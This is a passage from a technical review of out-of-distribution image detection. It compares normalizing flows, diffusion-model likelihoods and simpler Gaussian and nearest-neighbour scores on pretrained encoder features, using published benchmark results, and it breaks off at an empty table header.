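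Neither feature of the OOD image is unusual by itself, but the combination is rare. Its x1 is one standard deviation from the mean, and x2 has a standard deviation of about 2.1 over all ID images, so a value of −1 is ordinary. The flow can't detect an unfamiliar image whose features are (1, 2.2), because it receives only the features, and these are identical to the ID image's.

### The first test on image features

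In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a flow that fails on pixels would work on features. They extracted the features with an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They then trained a RealNVP with eight coupling layers on the features of one image set and treated two other sets as OOD. The table compares the AUROCs of this RealNVP with those of the RealNVPs they trained on pixels.

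| ID set | OOD set | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |

The encoder produced 1,792 features per image, more than half the number of pixel values (3,072), so Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions can't by itself explain why flows trained on pixels fail. They also trained flows on two sets of particle-physics measurements, using one class of event as ID and the other as OOD. The AUROCs ranged from 71% to 88%, and the ID class always had the higher average likelihood, so flows don't always rank unfamiliar data too high.

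The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about detection in practice. It used one encoder and three image sets that look nothing like one another, so it didn't test near-OOD detection. Even so, the hardest pair reached only 73%. Cook and colleagues later got 88.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a simple baseline that uses a classifier's highest class probability.

*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) reports a failed attempt to reuse the method on harder data, with a flow trained on features of Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-O as the OOD set. After about 50 epochs (passes through the training set), training produced invalid numbers, and lowering the learning rate only delayed this. The paper does not identify the cause, but the two-feature example illustrates a possible one. If the spread of x2 around 2·x1 were 0.005 instead of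 0.5, the best scale would be 200 instead of 2, and the log-likelihood of a typical ID image would be 4.6 higher. If x2 were exactly twice x1, the likelihood would have no upper limit, and training could increase the scale until the calculations produced invalid numbers. Real features may come close to this when some nearly duplicate others.

### Starting from a Gaussian

The flow in the two-feature example is linear, so it describes an ordinary Gaussian distribution. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, prove the general result that a linear flow trained to maximum likelihood has exactly the mean and covariance of its training data. This connects flows to what was then the leading detector, by Lee and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It finds the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by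 all classes, and then scores a feature vector x by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

score(x) = max over c of −(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

A deviation adds more to the distance if the ID features vary little in that direction. In the two-feature example, with a single class centred on zero, the squared distance is y1² + y2², which is 1.16 for the ID image and 37 for the OOD image.

A Gaussian can't represent curved relationships between features, or a spread that changes from one region to another. Zisselman and Tamar therefore add ten nonlinear coupling layers after the linear map. They initialize the last layer of each s and t network to zero, so that every coupling layer at first leaves its input unchanged. The model, which they named a residual flow, thus starts as the fitted Gaussian, and training adds only the departures from it. The linear map drops any direction in which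 the training features never vary, which removes one cause of unlimited likelihood. However, deviating in a dropped direction no longer lowers an OOD image's score.

They pool features from several depths of the classifier and train a separate set of coupling layers for every class at every depth, which means a hundred flows per depth for CIFAR-100. The final score is a weighted sum over depths. Both detectors can also slightly alter each test image to raise its likelihood, because this tends to raise the likelihood of in-distribution images more than that of out-of-distribution images.

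For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the residual flow detected OOD images from LSUN, a set of scenes, with an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 66.2% for the Gaussian detector. The flow reached 82.0% without altering the test images. The gain was smaller on SVHN, from 93.2% to 95.1%, and the flow did worse than the Gaussian detector, at 90.7%, when it didn't alter the images.

For these figures, the developers chose the depth weights using adversarially altered ID images instead of OOD images. When they chose the weights using 1,000 real LSUN images, the Gaussian detector scored 98.2% and the residual flow 99.0%. For this pair, access to examples of the OOD data helped the Gaussian detector more than replacing it with a flow did, but a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect has no such examples.

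### Results on near-OOD and far-OOD images

Cook and colleagues use a simpler detector. It takes features from one layer, uses one flow for all classes, and is tuned without OOD images. The flow is a Glow with ten blocks. The encoders are a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T (a small vision transformer) trained on ImageNet-1K. They compare the flow with methods that use the classifier's own outputs, such as its highest class probability. The last column shows the best of these methods on each OOD set.

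| Encoder and ID set | OOD set | AUROC of the flow | Best classifier-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| | SVHN | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| | Places365 | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| | CelebA | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | Textures | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| | iNaturalist | 81.8% | 96.4% |
| | SUN (scenes) | 78.6% | 94.4% |
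| | Places | 72.5% | 91.9% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1K | Textures | 92.9% | 85.5% |
| | iNaturalist | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| | SUN | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| | Places | 77.0% | 80.3% |

Cook and colleagues class only Gaussian noise, SVHN and Textures as far-OOD, and on these the flow leads by 7 to 9 percentage points. The only near-OOD set they tested, by OpenOOD's definition, is CIFAR-100, where the flow scores 85.9%, the same as the highest-class-probability baseline. They tested no near-OOD set for ImageNet. On iNaturalist, SUN and Places, the flow on ResNet-50 features did worse than every classifier-based method in the comparison, even though OpenOOD version 1.5 counts iNaturalist as far-OOD. The advantage is therefore limited to images that look very different from the training set, which are only some of the images OpenOOD counts as far-OOD.

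Medical images show a similar pattern. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, combined features from five depths of a ResNet-18 trained on horizontal CT slices of the abdomen. Their flow reached an overall AUROC of 93.8%, against 88.1% for the best of ten other methods. It perfectly separated the far-OOD sets, such as microscope images and photographs of skin. It averaged 90.2% on the near-OOD sets, but this includes two sets of chest X-rays at 98 to 99%. The other two, which show abdominal CT slices in different planes, must therefore average only about 80%.

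### Why the length of the vector matters

Dividing each feature vector by its length made a large difference in Cook and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10 features, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 85.6% to 96.5% and for CIFAR-100 from 57.7% to 85.9%. On ResNet-50 features, it raised the AUROC for iNaturalist from 49.8%, about chance level, to 81.8%. The gains were smaller with Swin-T, and results on SUN and Places got slightly worse.

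To explain the effect, Cook and colleagues write the class scores of a classifier with weight matrix W and feature vector z as:

Wᵀz = ‖z‖ (Wᵀẑ)

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the vector and ẑ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The direction ẑ determines which class scores highest, and the length determines how far apart the scores are, and so how confident the classifier is. A very clear photograph of a cat may produce an unusually long vector. A flow trained on the original vectors would give it a low likelihood because few ID vectors are that long, even though the image belongs to a training class. Scaling every vector to length 1 avoids this error.

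Short vectors cause the opposite error. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that, in Gaussian detectors, vectors with small lengths also have small Mahalanobis distances for many encoders. The detector therefore accepts some OOD images that should be easy to detect, because their vectors are short, but flags them after normalisation. The paper also finds that normalised features are usually closer to a Gaussian, with shorter tails. The exception was one family of vision transformers, whose features were about equally close to a Gaussian with or without normalisation. Detectors built on those features already worked well without it.

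Normalisation has a side effect that neither paper's explanation covers. All the normalised vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume in the full feature space. As with duplicate features, a flow can then raise the likelihood without limit, here by concentrating its density ever more tightly around the sphere. Normalised OOD vectors lie on the same sphere, so this can raise their likelihood too and doesn't necessarily help separate them from ID vectors.

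### Detection peaks early in training

Cook and colleagues trained one flow on CIFAR-10 features for 1,000 epochs. Its AUROC for detecting SVHN images fell from 96.1% after the first epoch to 84.4% after the last. The likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose during training, although the flow was trained only on CIFAR-10. A flow that fits the ID features more closely can therefore be a worse detector.

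Detection peaked long before the likelihood of held-out ID data began to fall, so the usual safeguard of stopping when that likelihood falls would not have prevented overtraining. The best number of epochs varied with the OOD set, the encoder and the type of flow, so Cook and colleagues trained for a single epoch in every experiment. The detector itself needs no OOD data, but the evidence for stopping so early came from its AUROC on OOD images. The settings that give held-out ID data the highest likelihood may not be the ones that detect best, which is the problem with the advantage claimed in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*.

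Zisselman and Tamar, by contrast, had found that the AUROC of their residual flow rose steadily during training, which they stopped when the held-out likelihood no longer improved. An ordinary nonlinear flow started with a lower AUROC and improved erratically. The two findings may be compatible, because the residual flow starts from a fitted Gaussian and has separate coupling layers for each class. Their training curves also cover only 300 iterations, on features from the first layer of the classifier, so a later decline is still possible.

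The type of flow mattered less than the training time. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Cook and colleagues measured 92.1% for RealNVP, 97.0% for Glow and 96.9% for Residual Flow (an invertible network, not Zisselman and Tamar's model of the same name). The order changed against CIFAR-100, where RealNVP reached 86.3% and Glow 85.9%. Residual Flow scored lowest there, at 80.3%, although it estimates densities best of the three.

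### Which classifiers have suitable features?

Cook and colleagues also trained flows on the features of 80 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and looked for properties that predict the AUROC for Textures. One property is tolerance, the average cosine similarity between the features of images in the same class. It is high when each class forms a tight cluster. The other is uniformity, which measures how widely the features spread over the sphere:

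uniformity = −log E[exp(−2‖z(x) − z(y)‖²)]

The expectation is over random pairs of ID images x and y, and z gives their normalised features. Uniformity would be 0 if all images had the same features, and 4 if every pair of feature vectors were at right angles, because the squared distance would then always be 2.

The AUROC had a correlation of 0.72 with tolerance and −0.68 with uniformity. The flow worked best when the ID features formed compact classes and filled little of the sphere, which leaves more room for OOD images to fall in regions of low density. Uniformity also had a correlation of 0.50 with classification accuracy, so more uniform features tended to accompany more accurate classification but worse detection. Tolerance had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.02). Cook and colleagues suggest that an ideal encoder would combine tight classes with wide gaps between them.

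The two correlations with AUROC may partly reflect a single fact. If all of an encoder's features lie in a small region of the sphere, images in the same class necessarily have similar features, so tolerance is high and uniformity is low. The comparison also used only Textures as OOD data, and a good result on Textures does not guarantee one on other datasets. ResNet-50 features beat Swin-T features by 5 percentage points on Textures, but Swin-T features did better by 10 points on iNaturalist, 3 on SUN and 5 on Places.

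## How well do diffusion models on pretrained features detect unfamiliar images?

A diffusion model can fit complicated data more closely than a normalizing flow because its layers need not be invertible. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) reports 2.99 bits per dimension for its best diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.35 for Glow, a normalizing flow. The closer fit does not make pixel likelihoods better at detecting unfamiliar images. A diffusion model that Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved when they trained the model on features from a ResNet-18 classifier instead. Ding's group and Järve's group both tested detectors of this kind on larger benchmarks and got very different results.

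### How a noise predictor yields a likelihood

A diffusion model on features starts from a process that gradually turns feature vectors into noise, as a time t runs from 0 to T. At every moment, the process shrinks the vector z slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

dz = −½ β(t) z dt + √β(t) dw

Here β(t) controls the speed and dw is a small random step. By time T almost nothing of the original vector remains, and the vectors follow a standard Gaussian. Let p_t be the density of the noisy vectors at time t. *Score-Based Generative Modeling* derives another process, with no randomness, that has the same density p_t at every time:

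dz/dt = −½ β(t) [z + ∇ log p_t(z)]

This is the probability-flow equation. The z term draws vectors towards the origin. The gradient ∇ log p_t(z) points towards where noisy vectors are denser, and the minus sign moves vectors away from there, so they spread out as random noise would spread them. The trained network estimates the gradient as −ε̂/σ_t, where ε̂ is the noise it predicts in a vector and σ_t is the noise level at time t.

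Solving the equation carries each feature vector z(0) to an end point z(T), where the density is a known Gaussian. The divergence ∇·v, where v is the right-hand side of the equation, measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart on the way. Adding it up over the whole path gives the log-likelihood:

log p_0(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt

The integral from 0 to T corresponds to the log-determinant in a normalizing flow. For example, if a single feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 over the ID images, the equation maps each z to 2z and the integral is log 2, the same correction as for a normalizing flow with f(x) = 2x.

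With many features, the divergence is the trace of the matrix J of partial derivatives of v, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For 768 features, computing every diagonal entry would take hundreds of passes through the network at each step of the solution. The trace can instead be estimated by εᵀJε, where each entry of the random vector ε is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The off-diagonal entries of J enter with random signs and cancel on average, which leaves the trace. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has trace 5. The vector (1, 1) gives 7 and the vector (1, −1) gives 3, which average 5. Each estimate takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once. *FFJORD* (2018), which applies the method to a related kind of flow, keeps one random vector for the whole solution. This keeps the equation deterministic while the solver works on it,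 and the estimate is still correct on average.

Järve and colleagues call the result the exact likelihood, but it is approximate in practice because both the learned gradient and the numerical solution contain errors (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026). Using more random vectors and smaller steps reduces the numerical error but does not correct the learned gradient. Errors in the gradient are the more serious problem for OOD detection because the network never trains on OOD features.

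### A vision transformer trained on labels

Ding and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the ID set and OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O as the OOD sets. They passed the images through a frozen encoder and trained a diffusion model on the ID features alone. The model is a plain feed-forward network with 12 residual blocks, and they used the same training settings for every encoder.

A class-conditional version of the diffusion model also receives the class that the encoder's own classifier predicts, both in training and at test time, so it estimates p(z | c), the density of features within class c. An image then counts as familiar only if its features are common for its predicted class.

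The results below are for a ViT-B/16 encoder. Residual measures how far a feature vector extends in directions where in-distribution features hardly vary, and ViM combines that distance with the classifier's class scores.

| Score | Class information | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | no | 95.98% | 94.25% | 99.12% | 91.41% | 95.18% | 22.83% |
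| Residual | no | 92.72% | 92.21% | 98.57% | 88.23% | 92.93% | 30.23% |
| Nearest neighbours | no | 93.54% | 92.95% | 94.68% | 88.86% | 92.51% | 39.20% |
| Class-conditional diffusion likelihood | yes | 97.37% | 95.41% | 99.49% | 93.15% | 96.35% | 17.06% |
| ViM | yes | 97.61% | 95.34% | 99.41% | 92.55% | 96.23% | 18.07% |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 97.48% | 94.24% | 99.54% | 92.81% | 96.02% | 19.45% |
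| Highest class probability | yes | 92.53% | 87.10% | 96.11% | 81.86% | 89.40% | 41.65% |

Among the scores that use no class information, diffusion likelihood came first on all four OOD sets, leading Residual by an average of 2.25 percentage points. The paper's text gives 4.11 points, but that is the gap on OpenImage-O alone, against a variant of Residual. These scores don't use class information directly, but the ViT learned from labelled images, so its features already reflect classes.

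With class information, the diffusion model beat ViM by only 0.12 points on average, and it did worse than ViM on OpenImage-O. ViM is also no longer the strongest competing detector. The normalised Gaussian detector of *Mahalanobis++* improved on ViM's FPR95 by an average of 7 points across 44 ImageNet models, though ViM matched or slightly beat it on some of them. The class-conditional diffusion model improved on ViM by 1 point with this one encoder.

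### Other encoders

Ding and colleagues featured the ViT because it had the highest average detection performance of their encoders. A developer without OOD images would not know which encoder detects best, so the results for the others matter just as much. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the same four OOD sets.

| Encoder | Type | Features | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
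|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer, labels | 768 | 95.18% | 92.51% | 92.93% |
| Swin | transformer, labels | 1,024 | 91.58% | 92.16% | 92.88% |
| DeiT | transformer, labels | 768 | 82.93% | 85.53% | 84.15% |
| ResNet-50d | convolutional, labels | 2,048 | 83.22% | 89.70% | 87.01% |
| RepVGG | convolutional, labels | 2,560 | 82.01% | 87.80% | 84.19% |
| BiT | convolutional, labels | 2,048 | 81.72% | 85.16% | 84.14% |
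| DINOv2 | transformer, self-supervised | 768 | 93.16% | 93.10% | 92.19% |
| DINO | transformer, self-supervised | 768 | 87.18% | 87.31% | 90.02% |
| MAE | transformer, self-supervised | 768 | 63.76% | 66.56% | 65.48% |

Diffusion likelihood scores highest with only two of the nine encoders. With DINOv2, it beats nearest neighbours by 0.06 points, but its FPR95 is slightly worse, at 32.2% against 30.5%. On convolutional features, it scores 3 to 6 points below nearest neighbours. Even when conditioned on class, the diffusion model scores 1.5 to 8.1 points below ViM with every supervised encoder except the ViT.

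Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional features need a larger diffusion network because they have more dimensions. Zhou, Zhou and Li (2024) had earlier found evidence for this in *NODI*. They scored images by the length of the noise vector that a diffusion model predicts for their features, taking the smallest length over all classes. For a finite training set, the best possible noise prediction has an explicit formula, a weighted average over all training vectors, so they could compare the network with it. On the 768-dimensional features of three vision transformers, the formula and the network reached nearly the same near-OOD AUROC. On the 2,048-dimensional features of a ResNet-50, the formula reached 93.2% and the network only 84.8%. The network's training loss on the transformer features was about a fifth of its loss on the ResNet-50 features.

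Dimension can't be the whole explanation, though. DeiT has the same architecture and number of features as the ViT, but diffusion likelihood still did worse than both simpler scores on DeiT's features. How the encoder learned its features must matter too.

The diffusion model failed most strikingly with MAE features. Its AUROC was 89.1% on Textures but 41.4% on iNaturalist, so it tended to score photographs of plants and animals as more familiar than ImageNet's own images. Nearest neighbours also fell below chance on iNaturalist, at 48.0%, which suggests that the features are mainly at fault. MAE is trained to fill in missing patches, which favours features that describe local appearance and does little to separate kinds of object. Training on labels seems to fix this. Zhou and colleagues used a version of MAE with a classifier that reaches 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Their noise-vector score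 reached 95.3% on far-OOD images and 88.3% on near-OOD images, the best near-OOD result their network achieved with any encoder. Their benchmark counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, so these averages are not directly comparable with Ding and colleagues' figures.

### Finding tumours without labels

Label-free detection is most useful where labels are expensive. Ding and colleagues tested label-free detectors on PatchCamelyon, a set of small microscope images of tissue. They trained the detectors on tumour-free images and treated images with tumours as OOD.

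| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni (trained on tissue images) | 89.38% | 88.36% | 89.05% |
| Pathology-SSL (trained on tissue images) | 81.49% | 85.28% | 75.78% |
| DINO (trained on photographs) | 61.29% | 60.77% | 61.14% |

Replacing DINO with Uni raised the AUROC by about 28 points, while the choice among the three scores changed it by at most 1 point with either encoder. Even the best combination of encoder and score is far from usable for screening, because its FPR95 is 45%, so at that threshold it would miss almost half of the images with tumours.

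Residual requires choosing how many directions to treat as normal variation, and it did poorly with Pathology-SSL because the usual choice suited those features badly. Nearest neighbours requires choosing a number of neighbours, which Ding and colleagues selected from ten candidates. Likelihood has no such setting once the model is trained, which they claim as an advantage. However, choices made in training do affect detection. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, with different learning rates, numbers of layers and training times, and the models that gave held-out ID features a higher likelihood also detected OOD images better.

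This result supports choosing settings by held-out likelihood, but Cook and colleagues saw the opposite with normalizing flows. One possible reason is that many of Ding and colleagues' models were underfitted, so a better fit still helped. Their comparison also covers only one encoder.

The detector takes little compute to train and run. Its 200 training passes through the ImageNet features took about 12 minutes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, and the trained model computes likelihoods for 1,500 feature vectors per second.

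### Three scores from one diffusion model

Järve and colleagues used OpenOOD's encoders, which are ResNet-18 classifiers with 512 features, each trained on the corresponding ID set. They rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 and trained a diffusion model on the rescaled features for 2,000 epochs. They then compared three ways of using the model as a detector.

Exact likelihood is log p_0(z(0)), which includes the integral. Prior likelihood omits the integral and is just log p_T(z(T)), the Gaussian log density at the end of the path. Up to a constant, it equals minus half the squared length of z(T), so it is lower when the image's features end up farther from the origin. If the ID features followed a Gaussian, this squared length would be the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the integral would be the same for every image, so the two likelihoods would rank images identically. Their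 rankings differ only because real features are not Gaussian and the learned gradient is imperfect.

The top-K diffusion loss uses the five classes that the encoder's classifier rates most probable for the image. For each class, the detector adds noise to the features at the highest noise level, uses the class-conditional model to predict that noise, and averages the squared error over 20 repetitions. A softmax turns the five negated errors into shares that add up to 1, and the score is the largest share. If the error for one class is 2 lower than for each of the others, the score is 1/(1 + 4e⁻²), or about 0.65. If all five errors are equal, the score is 0.2, however large they are. The score therefore measures how clearly one class fits better than the others and doesn't estimate density.

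The table gives average AUROCs on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets. The Gaussian, the simplest density model, treats all features as independent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 87.29% | 91.74% | 76.23% | 79.38% | 52.24% | 63.83% |
| Prior likelihood | 89.36% | 92.54% | 75.87% | 78.05% | 59.09% | 71.05% |
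| Top-K diffusion loss | 87.67% | 90.39% | 79.54% | 76.76% | 80.93% | 85.72% |
| Gaussian | 69.24% | 75.40% | 70.48% | 67.21% | 70.89% | 77.19% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 62.90% | 64.84% | 63.58% | 75.08% | 64.85% | 65.77% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 92.96% | 80.18% | 82.40% | 81.57% | 93.16% |

On CIFAR-10, modeling features instead of pixels greatly improves detection. Against SVHN, Glow trained on pixels scored 5.5%, while the diffusion model's exact likelihood on features scored 93.3%. Against CIFAR-100, which Glow could hardly tell apart from CIFAR-10, the diffusion model scored 86.5%. Its greater flexibility brought no clear gain over Cook and colleagues' normalizing flow, which also used ResNet-18 features and scored 96.1% and 85.9% on the same pairs.

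On ImageNet-200, exact likelihood was barely better than guessing on the near-OOD sets, with an FPR95 of 93% compared with 95% for guessing. The Gaussian, using the same features, did better by 19 points near-OOD and 13 points far-OOD, so the features contain information about unfamiliarity that the diffusion model's likelihood did not capture. Nearest neighbours beat all three diffusion scores in every column.

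Järve and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that better density estimators are better at detecting unfamiliar images, except on ImageNet-200. The mixture of Gaussians also fits that conclusion poorly. It is more flexible than a single Gaussian, and the researchers chose its number of components using held-out ID data, yet it did worse in five of the six columns.

The advantage of prior likelihood on ImageNet-200 may come from the order in which a diffusion model learns. In one training run, prior likelihood had begun to separate ID from OOD images after 59 epochs, while exact likelihood could not do so yet, though both could by the end of training. Järve and colleagues explain that diffusion models learn the noisier levels first. Exact likelihood also depends on the barely noisy levels, where the network must model the density in fine detail.

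### Scoring by reconstruction

A diffusion model on features can also detect unfamiliar images by how well it reconstructs their features. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) pools features from five depths of an EfficientNet into a vector of 720 numbers and scores each image by how closely the model restores that vector from a noisy version. With CIFAR-100 as ID, scoring by squared error gave an average AUROC of 86.4% over six OOD sets, and scoring by cosine similarity, computed separately at each depth, gave 97.2%. The best classifier-based method reached 83.7%.

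Detection was best at about 3 to 10 noise steps out of 100, because with almost no noise the model restores ID and OOD features equally well, and with too much it restores neither. Replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary autoencoder lowered the average from 99.7% to 81.2% in a comparison on CIFAR-10. The OOD sets in these tests were house numbers, scenes, textures, and handwritten characters or clothing. None was near-OOD, so the high averages cannot be compared with Järve and colleagues' near-OOD figures. Barkley and colleagues instead used a diffusion model on frozen features to measure typicality, and found that the difference between this model and a single Gaussian disappears as the encoders get larger.

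### Why the results differ

Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small, or trained too briefly, for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200. The number of classes alone is an unlikely cause, because Ding and colleagues' model worked with 1,000. Training time also seems an unlikely cause, because Järve and colleagues trained for about 1,130 minutes on a V100, an older graphics card, while Ding and colleagues trained for 12 minutes on a larger ID set. Convolutional features don't seem to explain the result either, because Ding and colleagues' detector still scored above 81% with them, though they lowered its score by several points.

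Overfitting is plausibly part of the answer. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Järve and colleagues saw the likelihoods of test images drift away from those of training images, which moves them closer to the likelihoods of OOD images. Their network also receives the sine and cosine of 128π times each feature to help it learn fine detail. These values repeat 64 times within one standard deviation of a feature. They may encourage the network to memorise tiny differences between training vectors, but this is only a guess.

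Class conditioning improved Ding and colleagues' results with all six supervised encoders, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. In Järve and colleagues' experiments, it changed the CIFAR results by about 0.1 points at most and lowered the ImageNet-200 results by 2 to 4 points. With perfect density estimates, conditioning should have only a small effect. Suppose there are K equally common classes, and c is the class under which z is most probable. Then p(z) is the average of the K class densities, so it lies between p(z | c)/K and p(z | c). The two log-likelihoods therefore differ by at most log K, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The difference is near that maximum for an image that clearly fits one class, and smaller for an image that fits several about equally well. Conditioning thus lowers the log-likelihoods of ambiguous images relative to those of clear ones, but only by a few units. Any larger effect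 would have to come from how well the network learns, which conditioning could improve or worsen.

The encoders also differ in their training data. Järve and colleagues used ResNet-18s trained only on the ID set, so neither the encoder nor the density model had been trained on the OOD classes. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K, which has many times more categories than ImageNet-1K, as the training data for all six supervised encoders. The ViT result may therefore be partly due to what the encoder had already learned about the OOD classes.

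Both groups set out to show that likelihood is not inherently useless for OOD detection, and a few clear successes are enough to show that. Ding and colleagues succeeded with the ViT, and Järve and colleagues with CIFAR-10. The stronger claim, that diffusion likelihood matches the best detectors, holds only for some encoders and ID sets. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later also found that diffusion likelihood scored lower than nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (96.4% compared with 97.6%).

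There is least evidence on near-OOD images at ImageNet scale. Ding and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark has only one near-OOD set, ImageNet-O, and leaves out SSB-hard and NINCO, the two that OpenOOD uses. Järve and colleagues tested both, with ImageNet-200 as the in-distribution set, and exact likelihood scored 53.7% on SSB-hard and 50.8% on NINCO.

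## Does the encoder or the density model do the work?

On ImageNet-200 features, the likelihood of a trained diffusion model was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than a Gaussian that treats every feature as independent. So when a detector on features does work, much of its performance may come from the encoder. This can be tested by keeping the features fixed and replacing the trained density model with a score that can be written in one line. If the simple score does as well, the density model is adding little.

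### Three simple scores

Let z be the feature vector of a new image, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the ID training vectors. Without class labels, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance has the log density:

log p(z) = −½ S(z) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

Here d is the number of features. The last two terms are the same for every image, so a larger distance always means a lower density, and the two scores have the same AUROC. Mahalanobis distance is therefore the likelihood score of a very simple density model.

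S(z) can be written as a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions along which the training features are uncorrelated. Direction i contributes a_i²/λ_i, where a_i is the deviation of z from the mean in that direction and λ_i is the variance of the training features there. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to S(z) in a direction with variance 4, and 100 in a direction with variance 0.01.

The nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance r from z to the k-th closest training vector, also estimates density. A ball of radius r around z contains k of the N training vectors, so it holds roughly k/N of the probability. Its volume is V·r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the density near z is about k/(N·V·r^d), which falls as r grows. This estimate assumes much less about the shape of the distribution than a Gaussian does, but the detector has to keep the training vectors, as *Bounding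 Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out. For ImageNet-1K with 768 features, that is about 980 million numbers, compared with about 300,000 for the Gaussian.

The residual score ignores the directions in which ID features vary most and measures what is left:

R(z) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(z − μ)‖

The columns of U are the m directions with the largest variance, and the developer chooses m. Some versions measure from a centre other than the mean. In the earlier two-feature example, where x2 is about twice x1, setting m to 1 gives a residual of 0.04 for the ID image and 1.33 for the OOD image. The OOD image's squared Mahalanobis distance was 37, and nearly all of that comes from the low-variance direction that the residual measures.

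Since all three scores are crude density estimates, the practical question is whether a more flexible density model improves on them.

### A Gaussian against a diffusion-based score

Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 pairings of an encoder with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. Both of their detectors use frozen features and no labels. The first is the Mahalanobis distance above, with 0.0001 added to each diagonal entry of Σ to make it invertible. The second, ReSCOPED, uses a diffusion model to measure how typical a feature vector is. It adapts a score that the same three researchers introduced for pixels in *SCOPED* (2025).

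ReSCOPED first trains a network of about 8 million parameters to remove noise from ID features, which takes two minutes on one graphics card. At a single, low noise level, the network's output gives s(z), the gradient of the log density of the slightly noisy features. The detector then computes the ratio:

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z))

The numerator measures how steep the log density is at z. The denominator, the curvature, measures how quickly that slope changes, summed over all directions. This sum is a trace, and one random vector is enough to estimate it, as when calculating diffusion likelihood, but ReSCOPED does this at one point instead of along a whole path.

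The ratio is useful because its two parts have the same average over the ID distribution. Integrating by parts, and using ∇p = p ∇log p, gives:

E[κ] = −∫ p ∇·(∇log p) dz = ∫ ∇p · ∇log p dz = ∫ p ‖∇log p‖² dz = E[‖s‖²]

For a Gaussian with the same variance v in all d directions, s(z) is −(z − μ)/v and κ is d/v, so T(z) is ‖z − μ‖²/(dv), the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d. T(z) is close to 1 for typical samples and close to 0 at the centre.

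Real features are not Gaussian, and their ratios may not centre on 1. ReSCOPED therefore fits a smooth density h to the ratios of the ID training features and uses −log h(T(z)) as its score, so it flags both unusually low and high ratios. This makes it a typicality test, so its results don't directly show how well diffusion likelihood would do on the same features.

The two detectors can disagree even on Gaussian data. If the variances differ, direction i contributes a_i²/λ_i² to the numerator of T, compared with a_i²/λ_i in the Mahalanobis distance, so ReSCOPED gives even more weight to low-variance directions.

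The table gives AUROCs. In each of the nine small-image pairs, the ID dataset is CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA, and the OOD dataset is one of the other two or CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-200 columns give averages over SSB-hard and NINCO. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are small, mid-sized and large transformers.

| Encoder | Nine pairs, Mahalanobis | Nine pairs, ReSCOPED | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200 near-OOD, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200 near-OOD, ReSCOPED |
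|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
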